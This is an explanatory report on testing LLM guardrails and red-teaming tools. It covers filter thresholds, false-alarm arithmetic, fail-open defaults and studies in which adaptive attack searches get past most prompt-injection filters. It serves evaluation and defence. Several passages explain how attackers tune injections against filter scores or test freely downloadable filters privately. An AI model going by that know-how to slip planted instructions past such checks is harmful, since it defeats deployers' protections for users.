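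This is a good objection to a bare list of failures, which looks much the same for a strong system as for a weak one. It is weaker when a tool helps a deployer compare two systems. garak, for example, compares a model's scores with those of a set of other recent models. garak's *Calibration* warns that a model can do well by this measure and still fail most of the tests, if the other models also did badly. The comparison is still useful to someone who has to choose one of the models.

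A deployer can also compare two versions of its system, using the same attacks, the same judge and the same number of attempts. The judge's errors will then affect both results in roughly the same way. If the success rate rises from 2% to 8% after someone edits the assistant's instructions, with 1,000 independent attempts on each version, the edit has almost certainly made the system weaker. A rise from 2% to 2.5% could easily be chance. If the vendor upgraded the judge between the two runs, even a large change might come from the upgrade.

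Comparisons like this are easy to automate. Promptfoo can run its tests whenever developers change their software, and Strands Agents' *Red teaming* advises developers to save each successful attack and repeat it after later changes. This catches old flaws that come back. Repeating saved attacks is a static test, however, and the same guide warns that a pass is "evidence, not a guarantee".

The most useful findings may be flaws in permissions and tools, because ordinary software can often fix them completely. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* describes tests of whether an agent can open another user's records or call functions its user isn't authorized to use. If an HR agent reveals a colleague's salary, the deployer can make the database check the user's identity before releasing any data. The agent then never receives the salary, so no prompt can make it reveal the figure. Promptfoo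 recommends this kind of fixed permission check and advises developers to treat every tool an agent can call as if it were open to the public.

The same guide suggests testing an agent's parts as well as the whole. A tester can examine only the step that chooses a tool, or record the agent's internal steps during an attack to see where it went wrong. Another test gives an agent a fact to remember, sends a message meant to corrupt that memory, and then asks a question that depends on the original fact. Failures in these tests show the developer which part to repair, which an overall success rate doesn't.

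### Is running a tool "red teaming"?

Some practitioners think the industry uses the term "red teaming" too freely. In cybersecurity, a red team may attack a company's networks, enter its buildings and deceive its staff, often without warning the defenders. *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, an essay by a developer who built testing tools at the company Giskard, describes a common and much smaller exercise, in which someone runs a set of hostile prompts, collects the outputs and produces "a nice report". The developer calls this adversarial evaluation and compares it to a vulnerability scanner, which checks a computer system for known flaws. The developer thinks everyone should do it as a first step, but says the difficult part of red teaming is imagining failures that aren't on any checklist.

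Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want "red teaming" to have a much broader meaning. They trace the practice to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century and see it as an exercise in questioning assumptions. Their version would begin before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue until it is retired. Lawyers, managers and specialists in the system's subject would take part along with engineers.

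No prompt-sending tool can do all that, but this doesn't make the tools useless, and neither work argues that it does. However, a buyer may pay for weeks of investigation and get an afternoon's scan under the same name. The Giskard developer advises asking anyone who says a system has been "red teamed" what they did.

### What human testers add

Microsoft's AI red team had used both methods in more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. It built PyRIT because testing everything by hand had become impractical. Bullwinkel and colleagues use automation to try more attacks and estimate how often a failure occurs. People still decide which risks matter, design attacks on whole systems and judge difficult responses. In their experience, language-model judges are good enough at recognising hate speech or sexual content but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine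 and cybersecurity, so the team sometimes asks experts.

Several of the flaws the team found were outside the model. One product that used AI to process videos relied on an outdated video component, and an attacker could have used a specially made file to gain access to internal systems. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. A tool that only sends prompts to a model would not have found this flaw. In another operation, testers combined several hand-written steps to make an application write and run a program that extracted private user data.

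These lessons come from the team's experience, and the paper doesn't include a count of the flaws that people found and the tools missed. The team also works for the company whose products it tests. The paper dates from January 2025, and AI systems have since become far better at finding and exploiting security flaws, so some of the work the team reserves for people may no longer need them.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 practitioners in China, including two contractors who tested other companies' systems. Eleven of the 15 red teamers had high hopes for automation but didn't rely on the available tools, which interviewees described as inaccurate or poorly matched to their needs. One contractor did use ChatGPT to turn one piece of misinformation into many versions for testing, which greatly increased what a small team could do.

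The interviews also suggest that human testers can come under pressure to hold back. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another said that after he found a way into the internal systems of a weather-forecasting product, angry managers ordered the team to stop. A tool can't be pressured this way, although whoever runs it could get a similar result by cutting the number of attempts. The sample is small, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, so the study shows that such pressure occurs but not how common it is.

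Cobalt's 2026 survey is larger and seems to strongly support human testing, which Cobalt sells. It covered 455 security professionals at organisations with more than 500 employees, including a small number of Cobalt's own customers. *Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 78% of security teams had experienced "critical false negatives", or serious flaws that automated scanners missed. Support for fully automated testing fell from 29% to 9% in a year, while 47% preferred to combine automation with human testers.

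The 78% figure is weaker evidence against scanners than it looks. It counts a team that found one serious miss in years of use the same as a team whose scanner missed something every week. Human testers miss flaws too, and the published results include no comparable figure for them. The question also covered automated scanners in general, so the answers don't show how well garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo performs. Some of the other answers are easier to believe because they are less convenient for Cobalt. For low-risk systems, 47% favoured automated testing, up 22 percentage points in a year, and only 42% planned to expand their human-led red teaming.

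Cobalt's records of its earlier tests suggest that flaws found by either method often go unfixed. When Cobalt analysed the data, customers had fixed only 38% of the flaws in language model systems, the lowest share for any type of system it examined. Cobalt had rated 32% of the findings in AI-related tests as high risk, compared with 12% for software in general.

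## How does a guardrail decide what to block, and what does it cost?

Most guardrails give each piece of text a score, and the application blocks, edits or logs any text that scores above a threshold the deployer has chosen. The filter costs little to run, but its mistakes can cost far more, because nearly all the text it inspects is harmless and even a low error rate can flag a lot of it.

### One request, from inbox to answer

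When the office manager asks the email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, a guardrail can inspect four things:

- the manager's request, before the model reads it
- the emails that the assistant fetches, where a stranger may have planted instructions
- any tool call the model proposes, before the application runs it
- the finished answer, before the manager sees it.

A deployer may not get all four by default. agentgateway, which passes traffic between applications and models, can send that traffic to Google's Model Armor for screening. According to agentgateway's *Google Model Armor*, the software submits the standing instructions, messages and tool results going to the model, but only the text of the answer coming back. That would cover the emails but apparently not the call to the "mark as read" tool. Check Point's and Fortinet's products do screen tool calls, according to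 Agent Security Index.

Guardrails handle long text differently. Amazon's filter divides it into units of up to 1,000 characters. Google Cloud's Model Armor checks up to 65,536 tokens, or about 260,000 characters, for prompt injection. Its documentation lists a separate result, "execution skipped", for longer text, and the service also skips files over 4 MB. The application has to treat skipped text as unchecked, because if it looks only for reported attacks, it will let the text through.

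Splitting text can separate a sentence from the context that makes it suspicious, and so can checking messages one at a time. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* says that the service checks each prompt and response without reference to the rest of the conversation. Joining the messages together could restore the context, but Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, the documentation for another gateway, warns that this reduces accuracy.

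The filter then scores the text. Model Armor reports low, medium or high confidence that something is wrong, and the deployer chooses which levels count as a violation. "High" flags only near-certain cases, while "low and above" flags anything slightly suspicious. In Amazon's service, the deployer sets the strength of the filter instead, so "high" blocks the most, according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A company that copied its settings from one service to the other could end up with a strict filter when it wanted a lenient one, or the reverse.

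Finally, the application acts on the result. Both services can block a text or just record the detection, and Google recommends recording first to see how much harmless traffic the filter would have blocked. Some filters can also edit the text, for example by masking a credit card number and letting the rest through. Kong warns that if an application displays an answer as the model writes it, unsafe text may appear briefly before the filter cuts it off.

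### What happens when the filter fails

A filter can crash, time out or become unreachable. When it does, an application that *fails open* lets the request through unscreened. One that *fails closed* rejects it, so during an outage users can't use the assistant until the filter is working again.

Google's Model Armor filter fails open by default in one Google service and fails closed by default in another. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a set-up in which the platform skips the check and continues if Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error. In Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*, the default is to fail closed.

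Whether a guardrail should fail open, letting requests through unscreened when its filter is down, depends on what those requests could do. A chatbot that only gives a shop's opening hours can reasonably fail open. An assistant that reads emails from strangers and can change the mailbox probably should not, though it could keep producing summaries with its tools switched off until the filter recovers.

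A filter can also work normally and stop nothing. When a deployer turns on Model Armor as a baseline for a whole project on the Gemini platform, it inspects without blocking by default. To block anything, the deployer has to change that setting, and to see any detections, they have to switch on logging. Users get ordinary answers in the meantime, so the only way to be sure the filter is blocking is to send a test message that it should block.

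Heavy traffic can also exceed a guardrail's quota. A million requests a day averages about 694 a minute, and checking both the request and the answer doubles that to 1,389. Model Armor's default quota is 1,200 queries a minute, so a deployer of that size would have to ask for a higher one before launch.

### Four kinds of filter

Many products combine several methods. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, for example, describes a guardrail as a combination of policies that can include word lists, content filters and topics the customer has banned. The costs below are for a check of 1,000 characters, or about 250 tokens.

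| Type | What it inspects | Typical delay | Cost of a million checks | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Words and character patterns | Usually under 1 millisecond | Often free | Misses rewordings; flags harmless text containing a listed phrase |
| Small trained classifier | One text, or one piece of a long text | About 5 to 65 milliseconds | $25 to $150 | Misses unfamiliar attacks; flags harmless look-alikes |
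| Large model as judge | The text and any context the deployer adds | Hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds | About $410 | Varies with its instructions; the attacker's text can mislead it |
| Customer-written policy | Whatever the underlying filter receives | That of the underlying filter | About $150 for Amazon's version | Goes wrong in cases its author did not foresee |

*Pattern rules* look for particular words or structures. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) describes a set of rules that adds 3.6 points for attempts to override earlier instructions and 3.1 for text posing as a system message. It subtracts 1.2 when the text seems to be about research or teaching and contains no stronger warning signs. Rules like these are easy to audit because a log can show which ones fired, but they detect only what the people who wrote them thought of.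 One request for the steps of a phishing attack scored just 0.9 because the rules give most of their points for tampering with instructions, which the request didn't do.

Rules can also make a filter worse. The researchers tested a simple word-frequency classifier on a set in which the harmless messages deliberately contained suspicious-looking words. With the threshold set to allow a 1% false positive rate, it detected 23% of attacks. When they added markers for explicit attack phrases, it detected only 1%. Harmless messages also triggered the markers, so the threshold had to be raised above the scores of most real attacks.

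*Small trained classifiers* learn from examples that people or other models have labelled as attacks or harmless text. They can recognise some rewordings that a list would miss, but they do best on text that resembles their training data. The classifier in the free toolkit LLM Guard did well on a conventional set of injections. On the set with suspicious-looking harmless messages, it detected no attacks when held to a 1% false positive rate.

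*A large model used as a judge* reads the text along with instructions about what to look for. It can also check whether the proposed tool call fits the manager's request. However, the judge is a language model reading an attacker's words, so it is itself open to prompt injection, as Willison's 2022 example of a fooled detector showed.

*A customer-written policy* describes what one deployer wants to forbid. Google gives the example of a support chatbot that must not discuss competitors, and F5's product accepts policies in ordinary language. This is useful because no vendor can know every company's rules. But a classifier or a judge still has to apply the policy, which brings that filter's delays and mistakes, and the policy's wording can cause more mistakes. For example, a ban on discussing competitors might block a customer's question about whether another company's cable fits.

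### How much delay and money?

The table's lower figure for small trained classifiers is a claim by the vendor Lasso, which advertises under five milliseconds per decision on ordinary processors. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) measured a guardrail made by their employer, FutureAGI, that runs on a specialised chip. It took a median of 65 milliseconds to label a text and about 650 to finish a written explanation. The application can act on the label while the explanation is still being written, which isn't possible with a judge that reasons before it decides.

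Delays add up when an assistant reads many documents. Checking 50 emails one after another would take about 3 seconds at 65 milliseconds each and more than half a minute at 650. Checking them in parallel avoids most of the wait but needs more computing capacity.

The $25 in the table comes from Google Cloud's *Model Armor*, which lists $0.10 per million tokens after a free monthly allowance. The $150 is based on the rate of $0.15 per 1,000 text units in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). Amazon charges separately for each type of policy, so a deployer that also blocks certain topics would pay about $300. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists word filters as free. Its rates for content filters and forbidden topics are higher in Amazon's separate European cloud, at about €0.26.

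The estimate for the judge uses Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google Cloud prices at $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. If every check includes 250 tokens of instructions and produces a ten-token verdict, a million checks cost about $410. The price doubles in January 2027. Longer explanations or more context would also raise the cost.

### Accuracy can hide opposite mistakes

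Avinash and colleagues also compared Protect with two other guardrail models and with GPT-4.1, a general model from 2025, on 1,000 texts. Of these, 411 were prompt injections. The published scores are enough to work out how many mistakes of each kind the models made:

| Model | Accuracy | Attacks detected | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | 97.2% | 399 of 411 (97%) | 16 of 589 (3%) |
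| WildGuard | 88.5% | 386 of 411 (94%) | 90 of 589 (15%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.5% | 283 of 411 (69%) | 17 of 589 (3%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 83.0% | 272 of 411 (66%) | 31 of 589 (5%) |

WildGuard and GPT-4.1 had similar accuracy, but WildGuard raised five times as many false alarms, while GPT-4.1 missed five times as many attacks. WildGuard would therefore better suit deployers who will accept more false alarms to catch more attacks.

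Protect's lead is less informative because FutureAGI sells it and trained it on examples from the same collections as the test. Llama Guard was also at a disadvantage because Meta designed it mainly to classify types of harm and offers Prompt Guard for injections.

### Why most alarms are false

About 41% of the texts in FutureAGI's test were attacks. The share is usually far lower in ordinary traffic, so at the same error rates, more of a guardrail's alarms would be false.

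Suppose an application receives a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, and its filter has a 98% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. The filter catches 98 attacks but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of its 10,097 alarms are real attacks.

If *a* is the share of requests that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then:

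share of alarms that are real = *da* / (*da* + *f*(1 − *a*))

When attacks are this rare, catching more of them hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if a filter caught all 100 attacks, 99% of its alarms would still be false. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share of real alarms to about 9%, and cutting it to about 0.01% would raise the share to half. The result also depends heavily on who uses the system. If one request in 100 were an attack, as might happen with a public chatbot that people enjoy trying to break, about half of the original filter's alarms would be real.

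If staff spent two minutes on each alarm, 10,097 alarms a day would take about 337 hours, the work of some 42 full-time people. Blocking automatically avoids this work but turns away about 10,000 legitimate requests. Either way, the filter itself, which could cost as little as $25, is a small part of the total cost.

False alarms become more likely when one task involves many checks. If each harmless email has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a summary of 50 has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Splitting long documents has a similar effect because each piece is another chance for a mistake. Real documents can also trigger filters more often than test prompts do.

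Deployers therefore have a strong reason to raise the threshold so that the filter flags only the clearest cases. They hear about false alarms from annoyed customers and overworked staff, while an attack that gets through may go unnoticed. Google suggests starting its prompt injection filter at a medium or high threshold, and moving to high if false positives remain a problem. It adds that the most sensitive setting may suit cases where missing an attack would be very serious.

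On harmful requests from a collection it had not been trained on, one of Akinrele and Gowda's classifiers detected 59% at a 10% false positive rate and 34% when loosened to a 1% rate. Applied to the million requests above, the 1% setting would miss about 25 more attacks but avoid about 90,000 false alarms, or some 3,600 for each extra attack missed. Many companies would accept that trade for a chatbot, but it could be a bad one for an agent that can transfer money. The classifier was trained on only 694 examples, so a commercial product's detection rate may fall less when it is loosened.

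Running two filters in sequence is a cheaper way to reduce false alarms. A fast filter checks every text, and a large model checks only the ones it flags. In the example, the large model would read 10,097 texts instead of a million, at a cost of about $4. If it had the same error rates as the fast filter and made its mistakes independently, the two together would catch 96 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. Real filters tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, and the large model can't catch an attack that the fast filter missed.

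### Is every fixed guardrail incomplete?

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust" against adversarial prompts. The proof comes from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), a paper by a NIST scientist that the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. The press repeated the claim in stronger terms, as in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), but the proof is narrower than that headline.

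The paper adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent, fixed set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true mathematical statements unproved. Vassilev models a guardrail as a *checker*, a procedure that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The main theorem assumes prompts of unlimited length and unlimited computing power. The argument runs as follows:

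1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.
2. Pick a number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts *x*, it is true that "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".
3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of such a statement. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found a verified pair, and output that prompt.
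4. This search program is short. The only part that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
5. It would therefore have output a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify any of these statements, although infinitely many of them are true.

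The unprovable statements are about how long a program must be to output a prompt, whereas a guardrail must determine whether the prompt is forbidden. The proof doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A filter that blocks every prompt misses no attacks, regardless of what it can prove. Such a filter is useless, so a theorem about useful guardrails would have to limit how many harmless requests they may block. Vassilev's theorem doesn't mention false positives. The search in step 3 also assumes a way to go through the forbidden prompts, which is close to what a perfect filter would need.

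A second theorem covers real models, which accept only a limited amount of text. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones could exist in principle. Vassilev points out that there are still too many prompts to test them all in practice.

There are stronger reasons to doubt that any useful filter is perfect. Vassilev notes that a question about how people break banks' encryption could be historical, academic or criminal. The right response to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund email also depends on facts that aren't in the text. In the email contest, some teams beat every filter they faced.

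Even if the theorem proved everything in the headline, it would be little help in judging a product's practical value, because it doesn't show how many attacks get through or how long an attacker would need to find one. A filter that misses one attack in a million is incomplete, and so is one that misses half. Vassilev also stresses that the theorem gives attackers no recipe.

NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem either. Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails to block them, and planning to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. An updated guardrail is still a finite set of rules, so it is still incomplete in the theorem's sense. Updating it is useful because an attacker whose old prompt no longer works has to spend time and money finding another.

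## How do advertised detection rates compare with researchers' tests?

Developers mostly test their defences against a fixed set of attacks, and the defences usually do well. When outside researchers let attackers adapt, or choose texts unlike those the developers used, the same defences often do much worse, though a few still do well. Detection rates depend on who is attacking, which texts the filter has to judge and how many harmless ones it may flag, so a rate reported without those details is a poor guide to how well a product will work for a buyer.

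### What the makers report

The table gives three makers' figures for their own defences. FutureAGI sells Protect. The other two defences come from research papers, and their figures appear in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama with extra training against prompt injection. DataSentinel is a detector that checks whether a text can distract a model from a simple hidden task.

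| Defence | Maker's figure | Test set | False positive rate | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | 97.2% accuracy on prompt injection | Disclosed; from the same collections as its training data | 3%, calculated from the published scores | Static |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% of attacks succeed | Disclosed; a public set of agent tasks | Does not apply, since it is a model and not a filter | Static |
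| DataSentinel | Misses almost no attacks | Disclosed; a public set of text tasks | Low by design | Simple adaptive attacks and one standard automated method |

All three makers disclosed their test data, so others can repeat the tests. Only DataSentinel's tests included an attacker who adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues later used much stronger attacks on two of the three defences, and succeeded against Meta SecAlign 96% of the time. They also got past DataSentinel and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as accurately as it would with no defence.

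### Twelve defences against a determined attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published tests of 12 defences. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Schulhoff, the industry critic. Three of the defences change the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three train the model on examples of attacks, four are filters, and two depend on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know.

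In the researchers' main method, one language model writes attack texts, the defended system processes them, and another model scores how close each text came to its goal. The program keeps the most promising texts and has the first model improve them, for up to 800 attempts. For some defences, the researchers instead trained a model to write attacks by rewarding it for success. The attack success rate rose above 90% against most of the 12 defences, although most of their makers had reported rates near zero.

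The researchers tested the filters on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The table shows the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The static rate is the share of scenarios in which one ready-made attack worked. The adaptive rate is the share in which the search found at least one working attack.

| Filter | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
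|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely helped even in the static test, since the same attack succeeded only 30% of the time with no filter. PIGuard did best against both kinds of attack, but with it switched on, the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even their small advantage if tuned to a practical false positive rate.

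The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of filter. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the static attack never worked, with or without a filter. A vendor that ran only the static test could truthfully advertise that no attack got past its product. The adaptive search still succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no filter, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. Part of the gap between the static and adaptive rates comes simply from more attempts, since the static test tries one text and the adaptive search can try hundreds.

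More than 500 people took part in a related contest with $20,000 in prizes. They typed text for an agent to read, watched what it did and tried again. Each challenge had at least one person who succeeded at it. Participants and the automated search both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. The participants together broke all 29, and the search broke 69%. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

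For each of Prompt Guard and Protect AI, the contest organisers ran the same scenario with and without the filter on six model set-ups. In nine of the 12 comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter on. This is most likely because different people made different numbers of attempts and some reused texts that had worked elsewhere, not because the filters helped attackers. But the figures show no sign that either filter held these attackers back.

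### What about ordinary attackers?

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They assumed an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. In the filter tests, the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger emailing an office's AI assistant normally doesn't see this score, and the office might notice hundreds of strange messages.

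These assumptions are more realistic than they sound. A typical successful search against a filter took only 21 to 46 attempts. Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Protect AI's filter are free to download, so an attacker can test attacks privately and send only the version that works. The attacker would still have to guess which model and instructions the office uses.

Knowing how a defence works helps attackers, but they can often succeed without that knowledge. MELON, one of the defences that depend on a secret, runs an agent a second time on a harmless task and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without details of how MELON works, and in 95% with them.

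The static column is the better guide to how a filter would perform against an attacker who sends one crude message to thousands of inboxes. But it covers only one template, and a filter may do better against other crude attacks. Nasr and colleagues call filters limited but useful, because they can stop some opportunistic attempts. Their study left out designs in which an agent commits to a plan before it reads any outside text. Their attack would fail against these designs in most of the scenarios, but the designs suit only some tasks.

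### Familiar prompts and new ones

A static test can also mislead when the maker trained the filter on similar examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten freely available guard models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones.

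Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It got 91.0% of the public prompts right but only 33.8% of the new ones. Harmless prompts explain little of this gap, although a filter that does nothing gets all of them right, and there were about 500 among the public prompts and ten among the new ones. Qwen3Guard's published scores imply that it detected about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

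The new prompts put requests in a professional setting, such as research or business, and some are hard to classify. In one, a person who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a vendor database. Young counted it as an error if a filter let such a prompt through, but a company might reasonably want its chatbot to answer. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, so the labels are at least consistent. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and Young chose styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

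Young argues that buyers should judge a guard model mainly by how well it performs on unfamiliar prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 did best by that standard, with accuracy falling by only 6.5 points. But its accuracy started at 56.2%, and it correctly passed only about two thirds of the harmless prompts. A filter can show a small drop because it wasn't very good to begin with. Comparing detection rates on new prompts at the same false positive rate would be more useful.

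Two of the models sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of classifying it. This happened in 13.6% of responses from Nvidia's model and 11.1% of those from Granite Guardian 3.2. An application that looks only for a "safe" or "unsafe" label would not normally show that text to a user, but it would need a rule for handling responses without a label.

One possible reason for Qwen3Guard's fall is *data contamination*, meaning that test prompts, or close copies of them, were also in the training data. The filter may then recognise those prompts without having learned to detect attacks in general. Young can't prove this happened. The new prompts were also written in a different style and may just be harder.

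*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a new guard model, provides more direct evidence of contamination. It reports training overlap of at least 27.1% with one prompt injection test, at least 21.3% with a general safety test and 10.0% with the attack prompts in a collection called S-Eval. Disclosures like this let readers discount the affected scores.

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts from S-Eval and another public collection. Qwen3Guard-8B again did well, with an F1 score of 88.4. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, so a score that high means the model detected at least 79% of the unsafe prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B scored 73.1, which means it detected at least 58%, but in Young's test it detected 22%. A buyer who saw only one of these results could mistake it for a general measure of how good Llama Guard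 is.

Wu and colleagues also asked the models to identify the words that made a text unsafe, and even the best did this poorly. Staff who review alarms can easily dismiss a correct one if its explanation is wrong.

### False alarms on legal contracts

Contracts are difficult for a filter because they are full of commands. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) ran 11 freely available guards on 683 commercial contracts from a contract-review service and 510 public ones. They split each contract into pieces, usually of 512 tokens, and counted the contract as flagged if any piece scored above the default threshold. All three work for Ivo AI, which reviews contracts with AI.

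They also planted instructions in 60 contracts from each group and checked whether the filter scored the altered version higher than the original. In the last column, 1.0 is a perfect score and 0.5 is chance.

| Filter | Clean commercial contracts flagged | Clean public contracts flagged | Telling altered public contracts from originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 1 | 0.59% | 2.35% | 0.51 |
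| Protect AI, version 2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0.52 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 1.02% | 0.20% | 0.66 |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 0.80 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 0.89 |
| deepset | 91.36% | 100% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

Protect AI's newer filter flagged about 100 times as many clean commercial contracts as version 1. However, a low false positive rate can be a sign that a filter isn't working, and version 1 hardly flagged anything. It detected three of the four bluntest planted instructions when given them alone, but flagged only 2% of the otherwise clean contracts that contained them.

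A stock legal phrase, "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof", contributed to version 2's false alarms. Adding it to a sentence raised the filter's score about as much as adding an explicit order to ignore earlier instructions. The length of contracts also increased false alarms. A typical contract had 13 pieces, so if errors were independent, a false positive rate of 7% per piece would flag 61% of contracts.

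Horizon Labs trained its filter specifically on attacks inside documents, and the filter did best of the 11 in the last column. But the score it gave a contract also tended to rise when the researchers added harmless text, so some of its apparent skill came from detecting that the contract had changed. None of the 11 detected a subtler attack, in which the contract merely states that lawyers have already settled a question. Their makers didn't design them to detect it, and such a statement could be true, as with the travel refund email in the first section.

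Large models did far better as judges. Heimann and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 read everything and Opus 4.8 check whatever Haiku flagged. This pair detected 90% of the planted instructions and flagged none of the clean commercial contracts, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone.

This is good evidence that a filter can handle contracts without constant false alarms, but weaker evidence that it can stop determined attackers, because the test was static and nobody tried to fool the judges. Some teams in the email contest managed to do so.

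### A guard model that stopped most attacks

The most favourable result comes from an adaptive test. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small open model with weak safety training. They used 100 harmful requests and ran the whole attack three times. The attack program had information about which safeguard was in place and tried a median of 720 prompts per request.

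The attacker succeeded on 74% of requests with no safeguard and on 3% with a guard model that checked both the prompt and the answer. The next best safeguard, which sends several slightly garbled copies of a prompt to the model and goes with the majority of the responses, lowered the rate to 65%. The other five safeguards, including a filter for unnatural text and two that monitor the model's internal activity, made no clear difference.

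The automated grader's mistakes do not explain the 3% figure, since correcting its labels by hand raised the success rates by at most six percentage points. The guard also cut the success rate on Llama 2, a model with stronger safety training, from 15% to 1%.

A different attacker did much better against the same guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a language model read each response and rewrite the request, repeating this about 24 times. This attacker succeeded 19% of the time against the guard on Vicuna. It was weaker in general and succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard. The guard therefore prevented few of its successes, although it had prevented nearly all of the other attacker's. The comparison is slightly unfair to the guard, because attacks on a safeguard started from the best prompts found without one and so had a longer search.

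The guard also made Vicuna less likely to answer harmless requests. Of 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, Vicuna failed to answer 8 by itself and 26 with the guard. Everyday requests would lead to fewer refusals, since most look nothing like an attack.

A detection rate can exaggerate how much a safeguard protects a model. One of the weaker safeguards, a monitor of Llama 2's internal activity, blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but almost none of those 514 would have worked without it. A seller could advertise a 64% detection rate for such a product even though it made hardly any difference.

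### Do layered filters fail together?

Security advice often recommends several filters in a row, on the theory that one will catch what another misses. How well this works depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If two filters let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same set of attacks, the share that gets past both is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two filters each let through 10% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If the correlation between their failures, ρ, is 0.5, 5.5% get past both. If they always fail on the same attacks, 10% get past both, so the second filter stops no additional attacks.

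Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how similar the safeguards' failures were across the 100 requests. Leaving out the guard model, which let too little through to compare, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard were about as similar, with a correlation of 0.62. Most of the similarity arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. They therefore found shared failures, but no sign that any particular pair of safeguards had a weakness in common.

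The researchers also attacked the safeguards in combination. Without the guard, the other six together let through 57% of attacks. This was slightly better than the 65% that the best of the six let through alone, but worse than the 47% expected from their separate results. All seven together let through 2%, which is too close to the guard's own 3% to count as an improvement.

With the extra layers, the full stack failed to answer 83% of the harmless lookalike prompts, compared with 26% for the guard alone. On a second set of 400 borderline but harmless prompts, it failed to answer 398. Some of the safeguards alter the prompt or the instructions, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused separately. A deployer therefore has to test the assembled system, because adding up the results for each part overstates both security and usability.

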